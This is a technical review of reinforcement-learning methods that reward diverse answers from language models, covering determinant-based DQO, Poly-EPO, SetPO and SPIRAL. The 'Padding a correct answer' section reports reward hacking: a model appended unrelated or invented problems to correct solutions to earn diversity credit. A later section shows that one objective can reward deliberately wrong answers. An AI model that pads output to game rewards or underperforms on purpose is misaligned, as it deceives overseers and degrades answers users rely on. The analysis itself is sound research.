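Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, brought the determinant to language models with a method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). They are a different team from the one behind *DRA-GRPO*. For each prompt the model samples k answers, and training maximises the expected value of

Σ r(yᵢ) + α · log det(L)

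minus the usual KL penalty. Here L holds the dot products of the answers' embeddings, which all have length 1, and α sets the weight of diversity.

Adding quality to diversity in this way is equivalent to lengthening the answers' vectors. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, a reward r has the same effect as multiplying the length of an answer's vector by exp(r / 2α). Quality differences count for more when α is smaller. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 multiply the lengths by 1.57 and 1.35 when α is 1, and by 6.05 and 3.32 when α is 0.25.

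Chen and colleagues show that when α equals the KL coefficient β, the best possible distribution over groups of answers is proportional to a determinant. The length of each answer's vector depends on its reward and its probability under the starting model. But ordinary sampling can't produce this distribution, because a DPP avoids repeats by choosing items jointly, while the model generates each answer independently. Training can spread out the distribution each answer is drawn from, but the draws remain independent. If the model outputs "river" half the time and "thief" the other half, two answers will still match half the time.

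### The identity matrix

When two answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a single repeat would outweigh every other part of the reward. Even eight different ideas with a pairwise similarity of 0.7 would have a log-determinant of −6.6. Chen and colleagues found that training was unstable and worked only with a carefully chosen α.

Their remedy is log det(L + I), which is never negative. The determinant det(L + I) is the same sum over subsets as in the denominator of a DPP. For A, B and C without quality, the sum includes 1 for the empty set, 3 for the single answers, 2 for the pairs and 0 for all three, so det(L + I) = 6.0. The three answers have no volume together but now get credit for the areas of their pairs.

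Unlike the sequential score, log det(L + I) has diminishing returns, and it meets the other conditions for the 63% guarantee on greedy selection. For example, adding A raises it by 0.52 when the set contains only B, and by 0.50 when the set contains B and C.

### Credit for each answer

The most direct way to train on this objective would be to add the group's log-determinant to each answer's own reward. Under GRPO, this shared bonus has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and the bonus raises both by the same amount. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own determinant reward in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, and Gao and colleagues prove it for group-wide rewards in general.

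One could read DQO's objective as giving all answers the same bonus in this way, and Chen and colleagues do begin with that formula. Their algorithm, however, replaces it with a leave-one-out credit, because the shared bonus makes the updates too noisy:

creditᵢ = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

L₋ᵢ is the matrix without answer i. Since the denominator does not depend on answer i, dividing by it reduces the noise without changing the expected update.

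Without A, the determinant falls from 6.0 to 3.64, so A's credit is log(6.0 / 3.64) = 0.50. B's credit is log(6.0 / 4.0) = 0.41 and C's is log(6.0 / 3.36) = 0.58. C has the highest credit because it is the hardest to replace, and B has the lowest because it lies between the other two. With α = 1, the totals are 1.40 for A, 1.21 for B and 1.18 for C, so diversity narrows the gaps here but does not change the order.

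Chen and colleagues prove that an answer's credit lies between 0 and log(1 + k). For embeddings of length 1, the maximum is lower, log 2 or about 0.69, and an answer gets it when its embedding is orthogonal to all the others. Each answer in a group of four identical ones still gets log(5/4), or about 0.22.

In the earlier group of six identical river metaphors and one thief metaphor, the similarity between the thief and each river is 0.7. The thief gets a credit of 0.46 and each river gets 0.15. If all seven also have a reward of 1, the totals at an α of 1 are 1.46 and 1.15. The thief's total is about 1.3 times each river's, almost the same ratio as under *DRA-GRPO*, which divides each reward by the answer's redundancy.

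Reducing the weight on the identity matrix increases the penalty for repeated answers. An answer in a group of four unrelated ones gets more credit than an answer in a group of four copies, by 0.47 with the full identity matrix, 0.85 with half of it and 2.1 with a tenth. Chen and colleagues divide rewards by an empirical maximum to put them on a similar scale to the diversity term, so a difference of 2.1 can outweigh quality altogether. On instruction-following prompts, reducing the weight to a tenth cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. Halving the weight raised the score to 6.72 and also increased variety, so the full weight, which is the default, may be too high.

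### The link to experimental design

Statisticians have long used determinants to decide which measurements to take. Suppose an outcome depends linearly on some unknown coefficients, and each possible experiment is a vector of conditions. A D-optimal design picks the experiments that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, the sum of z·zᵀ over the chosen vectors z. This minimises the volume of the region where the coefficients plausibly lie. Measuring twice under nearly the same conditions does little to shrink that region in other directions, much as a repeated answer leaves part of the embedding space unused.

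The determinants of the information matrix and the similarity matrix can differ when the number of vectors differs from the number of dimensions, although Chen and colleagues cite Sylvester's identity to treat them as equal. For A, B and C, the information matrix has a determinant of 2.0 and the similarity matrix has a determinant of 0. Sylvester's identity does apply after adding I to both matrices, and both determinants are then 6.0. The analogy therefore fits the version of DQO that Chen and colleagues train better than it fits the plain determinant from which they derive that version.

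One simulation uses 90 artificial vectors, of which 40 point roughly along one axis, 40 along a second and only 10 along a third. Uniform sampling seldom picks from the third axis, so it does badly if the unknown reward lies there. Choosing weights to maximise the log-determinant gives the three axes about equal shares. This is a reason to want coverage when the user's preferred answer is unknown. However, the simulation only reweights existing vectors, which is easier than teaching a model to write answers it rarely produces.

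### Does the determinant prevent clusters?

Chen and colleagues repeat the argument that average distance rewards a few far-apart clusters, and say that the determinant avoids this. The plain determinant clearly does, since any exact copy reduces the volume to zero, but the version with the identity matrix only partly avoids it.

One group of four answers consists of two pairs of copies, and the pairs have nothing in common. Another group has four different answers, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the others. The average distance is higher for the copies (0.67 against 0.60), but det(L + I) is higher for the four different answers (13.1 against 9). This example supports Chen and colleagues. If the four different answers have a similarity of 0.7, however, both determinants are about 9.0. And if the answers must lie in a plane, two copies of A and two of C score 9, whereas four answers spaced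 evenly from A to C score 8.25, so the stabilised determinant, like average distance, is higher for the clusters.

As a direct test, Chen and colleagues trained versions of a model to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, and sampled 100 recommendations from each. After ordinary GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average pairwise distance as the diversity score, it recommended four cities, mostly New Orleans (48 times) and Asheville (37), with Budapest and Barcelona making up the rest. With the determinant as the score, it recommended eleven cities, including Budapest (45 times), Chiang Mai (22), New Orleans (19), Hanoi (7) and seven others once each.

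The effective number of cities, which discounts rare ones, was 1.1 for GRPO, 3.0 for pairwise distance and 4.6 for the determinant. Most of the determinant's improvement over GRPO therefore came from having any diversity reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the two dominant cities under pairwise distance to widely separated clusters, but New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South, so geography probably did not separate them. The result comes from a single prompt, and they report only one set of counts for each method.

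### Results on general tasks

The larger experiments used two small models. Llama 3.2 1B followed instructions from the Dolly dataset, summarised news articles and wrote short stories, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model solved school word problems from GSM8K. On Dolly, Chen and colleagues compared DQO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the baseline reward instead of averaging over a group. They also compared DQO with a method that adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's choice of words. Distinct-4 is the number of unique four-word sequences in ten answers divided by the total number of four-word sequences in those answers.

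| Task | Method | Distinct-4 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly | Entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly | DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | Entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K | DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

The Dolly figures are reward-model scores, so "pass@10" there means the best score among ten answers, not a success rate. On GSM8K, DQO slightly lowered single-answer accuracy but raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts by 3.3 percentage points. The entropy bonus did better than DQO on GSM8K but lowered quality on Dolly. A third method, which gives more weight to correct answers that had low probability under the model, came close to DQO on Dolly. On GSM8K, its wording was far more varied (0.86), but its pass@10 was only 80.4%. DQO performed most consistently across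 the two tasks, though it was not the best on both.

DQO's small gain over PPO in single-answer quality on Dolly may not be real. The same DQO setting scores 5.92 in the main results but 6.56 in an appendix, and this difference of 0.64 is more than twice the gain of 0.27. The pass@10 scores match in both places, so the improvement in the best of ten answers is better supported.

Raising α, the weight on diversity, from 0.5 to 2.0 on Dolly increased distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.82 and lowered pass@1 from 5.84 to 5.42, while pass@10 changed little (8.79 to 8.69). On GSM8K, the same increase raised single-answer accuracy from 74.6% to 76.7%, and an α of 5 gave the highest pass@10 in that comparison, 93.3%. More weight on diversity therefore lowered quality on open instructions but not on arithmetic. DQO's distinct-4 on Dolly also depended on the number of answers per prompt. It was 0.62 with two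 answers, slightly below PPO's, and 0.79 with eight.

Replacing the embedding model or using a Gaussian kernel made little difference. Computing the determinant of such a small matrix takes microseconds, and training steps took about as long as they did without it.

Most of these diversity measures count words, although DQO is meant to increase variety of meaning. To check meaning, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and human raters which model's answers were more diverse, on a scale where 1 favours DQO and 0.5 is a tie. Over 18 prompts, people gave DQO an average of 0.66 and never rated it below 0.5, which is decent evidence of a visible difference. The correlation between the human and model scores is only about 0.4, although Chen and colleagues call it high, so GPT-4o-mini is a weak substitute for human raters on any particular prompt.

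### Padding a correct answer

On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues first tried a reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly found that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text moved the solution's embedding away from those of the other solutions, and it was not penalized because the checker had already found the right answer.

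One attempted fix multiplied the diversity credit by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would reduce the credit. The model adapted by adding unnecessary text that resembled the prompt. For example, after correctly adding up the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented a second problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Scoring the whole response with a reward model worked because padding lowers that score. This is why DQO's GSM8K results come from a reward model even though the task has checkable answers, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Any diversity score computed on the full text, whether or not it uses a determinant, can have the same problem if the quality score depends only on the last line.

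### Determinants for agents and video prompts

Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Instead of using text embeddings, they described each attempt either by the types of action the agent took or by the places it visited. An attempt's credit is the ratio of the group's determinant with that attempt to its determinant without it. The method standardises this credit within the group and adds it to the advantage.

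They also ran the same training with average pairwise distance for comparison, although they scored each version with its own diversity measure. The baseline succeeded in 91.6% of attempts. When the descriptions covered action types, the determinant version kept that success rate and roughly doubled its diversity score, while the pairwise version's success rate fell to 86.8%. When the descriptions covered locations, the pairwise version succeeded more often, at 90.5% against 87.8% for the determinant version. Neither measure consistently kept the success rate closer to the baseline.

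The pairwise version showed the clearest practical benefit. When Fu and colleagues made some relevant locations unavailable in tasks with known alternative solutions, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the baseline. They did not report this test for the determinant.

Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025), in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, train a language model to write varied prompts for video generators. They reward each new prompt for how much it raises log det(L + I) when added to a fixed reference set of good variants, and for staying relevant. The reward doesn't compare a prompt with the others in its group, so eight copies of the same unusual prompt would all get full credit. Variety among the model's own outputs has to come from how it is used after training, when it writes prompts one at a time and can see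 the earlier ones.

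## How does one score for a set teach each answer?

Distance scores and determinants give one number for a whole set, but training needs an advantage for each answer. Suppose a model writes two river metaphors and one thief metaphor, and the set's score is the number of different ideas in it, which is 2. The table shows three ways to turn that score into credit for each answer.

| Rule | River | River | Thief |
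|---|---|---|---|
| Share the set's score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Sharing gives every answer the full score, so the second river answer gets as much credit as the thief answer. Leave-one-out, used in DQO, gives each answer only the amount the score would drop without it. Removing either river answer leaves the score unchanged, so neither gets any credit, even though removing both would lower the score. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages how much the score changes when each answer is added, over every possible order of adding them. The two river answers then split the credit for their idea.

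*CASI* (2026) applies Shapley values to a model that issues several search queries at once and receives one reward for the combined results. In five training runs, this led to better sets of queries than sharing the reward or scoring each query alone. But sharing the reward is also a valid way to train, as *CASI* acknowledges. Credit doesn't have to be divided fairly within each set as long as it pushes the model in the right direction on average, and several ways of dividing it do that.

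### Set reinforcement learning

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general problem a name, set reinforcement learning, or set RL. The model draws n answers to a prompt independently, a function f scores them together, and training maximises the expected score:

J = E[f(y₁, …, yₙ)]

The function f can be almost anything. If it is the average reward of the answers, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Set Reinforcement Learning*, a later note by Hamid, Orney and colleagues, uses the term "set reinforcement learning" only for scores that don't reduce this way, such as the best reward in the set.

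The gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights, is

∇J = E[(f − b) · Σ ∇log p(yᵢ)]

Here b is a baseline, such as the average score of a set, and ∇log p(yᵢ) is the change in the weights that makes answer yᵢ more likely. Every answer in a set has the same multiplier, f − b. If a set contains seven excellent metaphors and a garbled sentence, the update makes the garbled sentence more likely too. This error averages out over many sets, because sets with a garbled sentence score worse on average than sets without one. But that takes many sets, and the model must generate n new answers for each.

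*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more efficient method that reuses the same answers in many sets. The model samples N answers to a prompt. The algorithm scores every possible set of n answers, where n is smaller than N, and subtracts the average score of all the sets from each set's score. Each answer's credit is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. This credit, called the marginal set advantage, replaces the usual advantage in GRPO.

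In the main experiment, the model writes only eight answers per prompt (N = 8), but these form 70 different sets of four (n = 4), and each answer belongs to 35 of the sets. If scoring every set takes too much compute, one can score a random selection instead.

N must be larger than n. If all eight answers formed a single set, every advantage would be zero, just as a determinant bonus shared by the whole group cancels out under GRPO.

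### Why the estimate is unbiased

A gradient estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient. Here it can also equal a fixed multiple of the true gradient, because the learning rate can absorb the constant. The eight answers are drawn independently from the same model, so any four of them have the same distribution as four new answers. Averaging over all 70 sets of four, which gives what statisticians call a U-statistic, therefore reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

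The average that the algorithm subtracts includes the scores of sets that do not contain a given answer y, but these scores do not change y's update on average. The term ∇log p(y) averages to zero over the model's own answers, because probabilities add up to 1 and one answer's probability can rise only if others fall. The average stays zero when the term is multiplied by a number that is independent of y, such as the score of a set without y.

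The subtracted average also includes sets that contain y, which removes part of the signal. It removes the same fraction in every direction, so the resulting gradient is N/n − 1 times the true gradient. This factor is 1 for eight answers in sets of four, and 1/3 for four answers in sets of three.

We can check the recipe on a score with a known result. If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the sets have two answers each, and f is the average reward, then each correct answer gets a credit of +0.083 and the wrong one gets −0.25. These credits are exactly a third of what we get by subtracting the group's average from each reward.

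The proof assumes that a set's score depends only on the answers in it. In *Poly-EPO*, however, a judge model sorts all eight answers into clusters in one call, so the four answers outside a set could influence how the judge groups the four inside it. The effect is probably small, but the guarantee does not strictly cover the procedure that Orney and colleagues ran.

### Pass@k and max@k as set scores

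Pass@k fits this framework directly. The set size is k, and f is 1 if any answer in the set is correct and 0 otherwise. If a single answer is correct with probability p, Orney and colleagues show that the expected credits are

correct answer: (1 − p)ᵏ

wrong answer: −p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 4 and a hard problem with p = 0.1, a correct answer gets +0.66 and a wrong one −0.07. At p = 0.5 the credits are +0.06 and −0.06, and at p = 0.9 both are below 0.001 in size. Pass@k training therefore concentrates its updates on problems the model seldom solves. With eight answers and sets of four, every set passes once five answers are correct, so no answer gets credit.

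*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by differentiating pass@k. The result is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which is k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. *RSPO* (2025) gives an example with p = 0.5 and k = 10, where fewer than one set in a thousand fails, so raising the success rate further is redundant.

These credits depend only on whether an answer is correct. Six copies of one correct solution get the same credit as six different correct solutions, so pass@k does not reward variety itself. It can protect variety indirectly, because it stops reinforcing the common solution once the model solves a problem reliably.

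The version for graded rewards is max@k, where f is the best reward in the set. *RSPO* identifies a problem with max@k that it calls hitchhiking, in which a weak answer shares the credit of a strong one in the same set. Averaging over subsets reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, when four answers with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 are scored in sets of two, the best gets +0.22, the next −0.05, and the last two −0.08 each. The 0.2 answer scores as well as the 0.4 answer because it is never the best in its pair and so always gets its partner's reward.

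Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, proposed several estimators for max@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) argues that these estimators can overestimate advantages, and proposes one whose advantages average to zero. The subset recipe has this property when it uses all the sets, because the credits in a group then add up to zero.

### The polychromic objective

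To reward variety directly, Hamid and colleagues multiply a set's average reward by its diversity. They call the result a polychromic ("many-coloured") objective. In *Poly-EPO* the diversity is the number of distinct strategies divided by the size of the set:

f = (average reward) × (distinct strategies / n)

For example, suppose four answers are scored in sets of two. Answers 1 and 2 are correct and use strategy a, answer 3 is correct and uses strategy b, and answer 4 is wrong and uses strategy c.

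Answers 1 and 2 have an average reward of 1 but share one strategy, so their set scores 0.5. Answer 3 paired with either of them scores 1. Each of the three pairs that include answer 4 has two strategies but an average reward of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. The average score of the six pairs is 0.667.

| Answer | Scores of its three pairs | Average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, a) | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
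| 2 (correct, a) | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 3 (correct, b) | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.833 | +0.167 |
| 4 (wrong, c) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.167 |

GRPO would reinforce all three correct answers equally. Here the update reinforces only the one whose strategy differs from the others, and it neither reinforces nor penalizes the two that share a strategy.

Hamid and colleagues first tried the objective on small agents, not language models. The agents moved through grid worlds of several rooms, following instructions such as going to an object or picking it up. Two attempts counted as different if they visited different sets of rooms. The training algorithm, a version of PPO, had to reset the environment to chosen states and run extra attempts from each, which takes substantial resources and is often impossible. The algorithm had the highest success rate on three of five tasks, beating the best alternative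 by six to seven percentage points, and came within a point of the best on the other two.

In another test, an agent had to name triangles in a graph it could not see. Before reinforcement learning, it found 57 valid triangles, all different. After training with ordinary PPO, it found 84, but only 48 were different. With the polychromic objective, it found 77, of which 76 were different.

Hamid and colleagues also prove that the polychromic update limits collapse when a policy makes a single choice and earns a reward of 0 or 1. The update stops raising the probability of a correct action once that probability passes some threshold below 1. Their proof uses a stricter measure of diversity, which is zero when all the answers match, whereas in *Poly-EPO* a set of n matching answers still has a diversity of 1/n.

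### Credit for a wrong answer

Now suppose that the three correct answers all use strategy a, the wrong answer uses strategy b, and each set contains three answers. The set of three correct answers scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.333. Each of the other three sets has two correct answers and two strategies, so it scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444. The average score over the four sets is 0.417. The wrong answer belongs only to the higher-scoring sets and gets +0.028, while each correct answer gets −0.009, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct ones less likely.

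Orney and colleagues intend this, because they want a model to keep working on a promising method before it produces correct answers. For example, a programmer who tries dynamic programming should refine it even if the first versions fail their tests, instead of going back to a slow exhaustive search. A common way to encourage such exploration is to give each answer the reward r + λd, where d is its own diversity (between 0 and 1) and λ sets the weight. A wrong answer then has a positive advantage only if d exceeds the average diversity by more than p/λ, where p is the fraction of correct answers. With λ = 0.5, this is impossible once more than half the answers are correct. Under the polychromic objective, the incentive to explore remains as accuracy rises, and there is no λ to tune.

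The incentive grows with accuracy. The table uses the main experiment's settings, eight answers and sets of four. It shows the credits when one wrong answer has its own strategy and the other seven answers share another.

| Correct answers among the seven | Novel wrong answer | Each common correct answer | Each common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.063 | −0.009 | – |
| 4 | +0.036 | +0.018 | −0.036 |
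| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the middle row, the novel wrong answer earns twice as much as a correct one. In the last row, where every answer fails, all sets score zero, so trying something new earns no credit. The exploration bonus is largest on problems that the model nearly always solves. It is missing from problems that the model cannot solve, where it would seem most useful. Exploring on easy problems could still help with hard ones, since the same weights handle both and a method practised on one problem may work on another. A correct answer with a new strategy also still earns more than a wrong one. The novel answer in the first row would get +0.125 if it were correct.

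The objective can even favour a model that sometimes fails on purpose, so to speak. Suppose a problem has one correct strategy and the model also knows one wrong strategy, and it chooses the correct one with probability p. With sets of four, the expected score is

p/2 − p⁴/4

The expected score is highest at p = 0.79, so a model trained to maximize it would give a wrong answer about a fifth of the time. If every wrong answer used a different strategy, the best p would be 2/3. The incentive to give wrong answers disappears with sets of two, or if the model can choose equally among three correct strategies. Maximizing the score therefore also serves the user on problems with many good solutions. On a problem with only one, crediting wrong answers seems defensible temporarily during training, but not as the final objective.

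How harmful this is depends partly on what counts as a new strategy. *Poly-EPO* instructs its judge to ignore final answers and arithmetic slips, so a failed attempt at the usual method stays in that method's cluster. The judge does treat splitting into cases and squaring both sides as different strategies for removing an absolute value. Orney and colleagues found that the model sometimes guessed an answer without any working or wrote gibberish, so the judge puts such responses in a separate cluster that adds nothing to a set's diversity. A correct guess still counts towards the average reward.

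### Poly-EPO on mathematics

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no instruction training, on the 53,000 problems of the Polaris-53k dataset. One baseline was GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The other, GRPO+DIV, added a diversity bonus to each answer's reward, based on the same judge's clusters. An answer alone in its cluster gets the full bonus, and an answer that shares its cluster with three others gets a seventh of it.

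On six test sets, mostly from mathematics competitions, the *Poly-EPO* model's pass@k rose more steeply with k than either baseline's, with gains of up to 20%. The model before training overtook both baselines at k = 32. Ordinary reinforcement learning had therefore made the model less likely to find a solution in 32 attempts, and adding a diversity bonus for individual answers had not prevented this.

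Under GRPO, the number of different strategies among correct answers began to fall after about 200 training steps. It stayed roughly level under GRPO+DIV and rose steadily under *Poly-EPO*. The same model counted these strategies and supplied the training signal, so part of the rise could come from learning what that judge counts as different. Pass@k is better evidence than the strategy count because it doesn't depend on the judge. The point at which the texts of answers to the same problem diverge doesn't depend on the judge either, and it came much earlier for the *Poly-EPO* model than for the GRPO model.

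In majority voting, the most frequent of k answers wins. After *Poly-EPO* training, the winning answer received a smaller share of the votes but was correct at least as often as under the baselines, and the advantage tended to grow with k. The extra variety evidently did not consist mainly of random errors, which would have made the vote less accurate.

Orney and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two tasks with unlimited correct solutions. One was to multiply large numbers by breaking them into convenient parts, and the other was to find a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. With GRPO, the model soon settled on a single successful strategy, while with *Poly-EPO* it found more than five times as many. In the equation task, however, each different pair counts as a separate strategy, so (1, 11) and (2, 17) count as two even if the model found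 them by the same method.

It is hard to say which part of the method produced the gains. The GRPO baseline averages its update over the length of each answer, whereas *Poly-EPO* divides by a fixed maximum length, so they differ in more than the reward. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of giving credit to wrong answers either, since GRPO+DIV can also reward a wrong answer for being unusual.

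### SetPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, use leave-one-out credit instead of subsets. They convert each answer to an embedding and compute its average similarity m to the other answers in its group. The diversity of the group is the average of −log(1 + m), which is higher when the answers are less alike. The algorithm adds each answer's leave-one-out credit s, times a weight λ, to the usual advantage:

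sᵢ = D(group) − D(group without i)

new advantage = old advantage + λ · sᵢ

In a group of six identical rivers and one thief whose similarity to each river is 0.7, the thief gets a credit of +0.045 and each river gets −0.008. Li and colleagues prove that making an answer more similar to any other answer always lowers its credit. They also prove that if one answer is no more similar than another to every other member of the group, and less similar to at least one, it gets the higher credit. Rarer answers therefore get more credit, regardless of quality. A garbled sentence would get more diversity credit than the thief, and only its low reward would count against it.

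DQO had already used leave-one-out credit with a determinant in 2025, although *SetPO* describes its method as the first explicit set-level diversity objective for this kind of training.

In a toy test, a policy chose among twelve modes, only four of which earned a reward. Under GRPO, the answers gathered in one dominant cluster. With the diversity credit added, the answers stayed spread over several clusters and still covered the rewarded modes late in training.

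Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K, with six answers per problem, and added the credit to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO. The table gives the average single-answer accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Algorithm | Without credit | With credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| 7B | GSPO | 48.4 | 51.1 |
| 7B | DAPO | 51.7 | 53.8 |
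| 1.5B | GRPO | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| 1.5B | GSPO | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| 1.5B | DAPO | 44.7 | 46.7 |

The results are averages over five random seeds, and every combination improved. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model trained with GRPO went from 15.4% to 21.6%, a gain of 6.2 points (the paper prints 8.2). A 32-billion-parameter model gained almost 5 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The extra computation increased training time by less than 10%.

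These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change to the advantage. For GRPO on mathematics, λ was 0.05, so in the example the thief's advantage would exceed a river's by less than 0.003. GRPO's advantages for correctness are often a hundred times as large. The gains may be this large because a model that solves about nine in ten GSM8K problems will often get all six answers right, which makes the ordinary advantages all zero and leaves the diversity credit as the only signal.

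Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, provides a direct measure of variety. With seven answers per problem in training, the number of problems for which the model found at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of solutions on those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5. Some of these solutions may be the same idea in a different order. Li and colleagues illustrate the model's variety with seven ways to make 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3, but all seven are rearrangements of either 54 + (24 − 21) × 3 or 54/3 + 24 + 21.

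### Does leave-one-out credit break the set objective?

Hamid, Orney and their colleagues define set RL so that all the answers in a set must receive the same signal. A baseline computed from the other answers gives each answer its own signal, so *Poly-EPO* describes leave-one-out estimators as "disallowed". However, in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of the set without answer i from the score of the full set, and prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased.

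The proof shows that leave-one-out and sharing are two estimates of the same gradient because, as with DQO's credit, the part that leave-one-out removes does not depend on answer i.

Leave-one-out and the marginal set advantage are close for pass@k. Under leave-one-out, a wrong answer always gets 0, and a correct answer gets (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ on average. With k = 4 and p = 0.5, those values are 0 and 0.125, while the marginal set advantage gives −0.0625 and +0.0625. The gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 0.125 either way. Orney and colleagues stress that set RL gives wrong answers a negative advantage here, but adding the same constant to every answer's credit does not change the expected update.

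A wrong answer can earn credit even when the answers don't share the set's score. If the four answers from the earlier example (three correct with strategy a, one wrong with strategy b) form a single set, the polychromic score is 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. It falls to 0.333 without the wrong answer and rises to 0.444 without one of the correct ones. Leave-one-out subtracts these scores from 0.375, giving the wrong answer +0.042 and each correct one −0.069. Under both sharing and leave-one-out, the wrong answer earns credit because the score multiplies the set's reward by its diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* instead multiplies reward by diversity for each answer, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero earns nothing.

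The subset recipe also eventually gives each answer its own number, so the answers share credit only in an intermediate step. "Disallowed" is best read as part of a definition, not as a warning that the training would go wrong.

The choice still affects how noisy the updates are. With pass@k and a single set of k answers, leave-one-out gives credit only when exactly one answer is correct. This happens most often when p is about 1/k, which is also where Tang and colleagues expect the learning signal to be densest. Forming many subsets from a larger group spreads the credit over more answers, but the model has to write more of them. A direct comparison of the two estimates on the same objective would be more informative than the argument over definitions, but neither side has published one.

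### A set score without a diversity term

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) makes a milder case against leave-one-out. With pass@k or majority voting, the final answer is one of the answers in the set, so it is easy to tell which one deserves the credit. *SPIRAL*'s model first writes several attempts at a problem, then reads a set of them and writes a new final answer. The set's score is the chance that this final answer is correct. If two wrong attempts each contain half of the solution, the credit belongs to the combination.

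Leave-one-out would still be unbiased here, but it would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to write new final answers for each reduced set. *SPIRAL* uses the subset recipe for the attempts and ordinary reinforcement learning for the final answers. Its objective contains no measure of diversity and needs no judge to sort strategies. Variety increases the reward only if it helps the model reach a correct final answer. A wrong attempt can earn credit, but only if the sets that contain it lead to better final answers than the other sets.

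The recipe fits slightly less well here than before, because its proof assumes that the order of the answers in a set doesn't matter, and language models are sensitive to the order of what they read. Hamid and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased if one samples from all possible orderings, but they sampled unordered sets to get more varied sets.

Hamid and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on mathematics problems, giving *SPIRAL* and GRPO the same number of tokens per problem. When the models combined their own attempts over several rounds, *SPIRAL* had up to 13.5% higher accuracy than the alternatives. That comparison favours *SPIRAL*, since GRPO had not trained its model to combine attempts. Pass@k is a fairer test because neither model combines its attempts, and on it they report up to 11 times the scaling efficiency of GRPO. The two methods were about equally accurate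 with a single attempt per problem and similar under majority voting.

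## Should quality and diversity be multiplied, added or gated?

A training method that measures both quality and diversity has to combine the two scores into one reward. It can multiply them, add them with a weight on diversity, or use a quality gate, which adds the diversity score only for answers above a quality threshold.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the time prompt: two river metaphors, a thief metaphor and a garbled sentence. Let an answer's diversity be the share of the other three answers that differ from it in meaning. Each river metaphor then scores 2/3, and the thief metaphor and the garbled sentence each score 1. The table shows the rewards, with the gate set at a quality of 0.5.

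| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Multiplied | Added, weight 1 | Added, weight 10 | Gated, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 7.57 | 7.57 |
| River | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| Thief | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 10.70 | 10.70 |
| Garbled | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 10.10 | 0.10 |
| Group average | | | 0.48 | 1.46 | 8.96 | 6.46 |

GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Under both multiplication and addition with a weight of 1, the thief metaphor scores highest, both river metaphors score above average, and the garbled sentence scores well below average. If the weight in the sum is raised past 2.4, the garbled sentence outscores the better river metaphor. At a weight of 10, the garbled sentence is above average and both river metaphors are below it, so the model learns to write more nonsense and fewer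 good metaphors. With a gate, raising the weight only pushes the garbled sentence further below the other answers.

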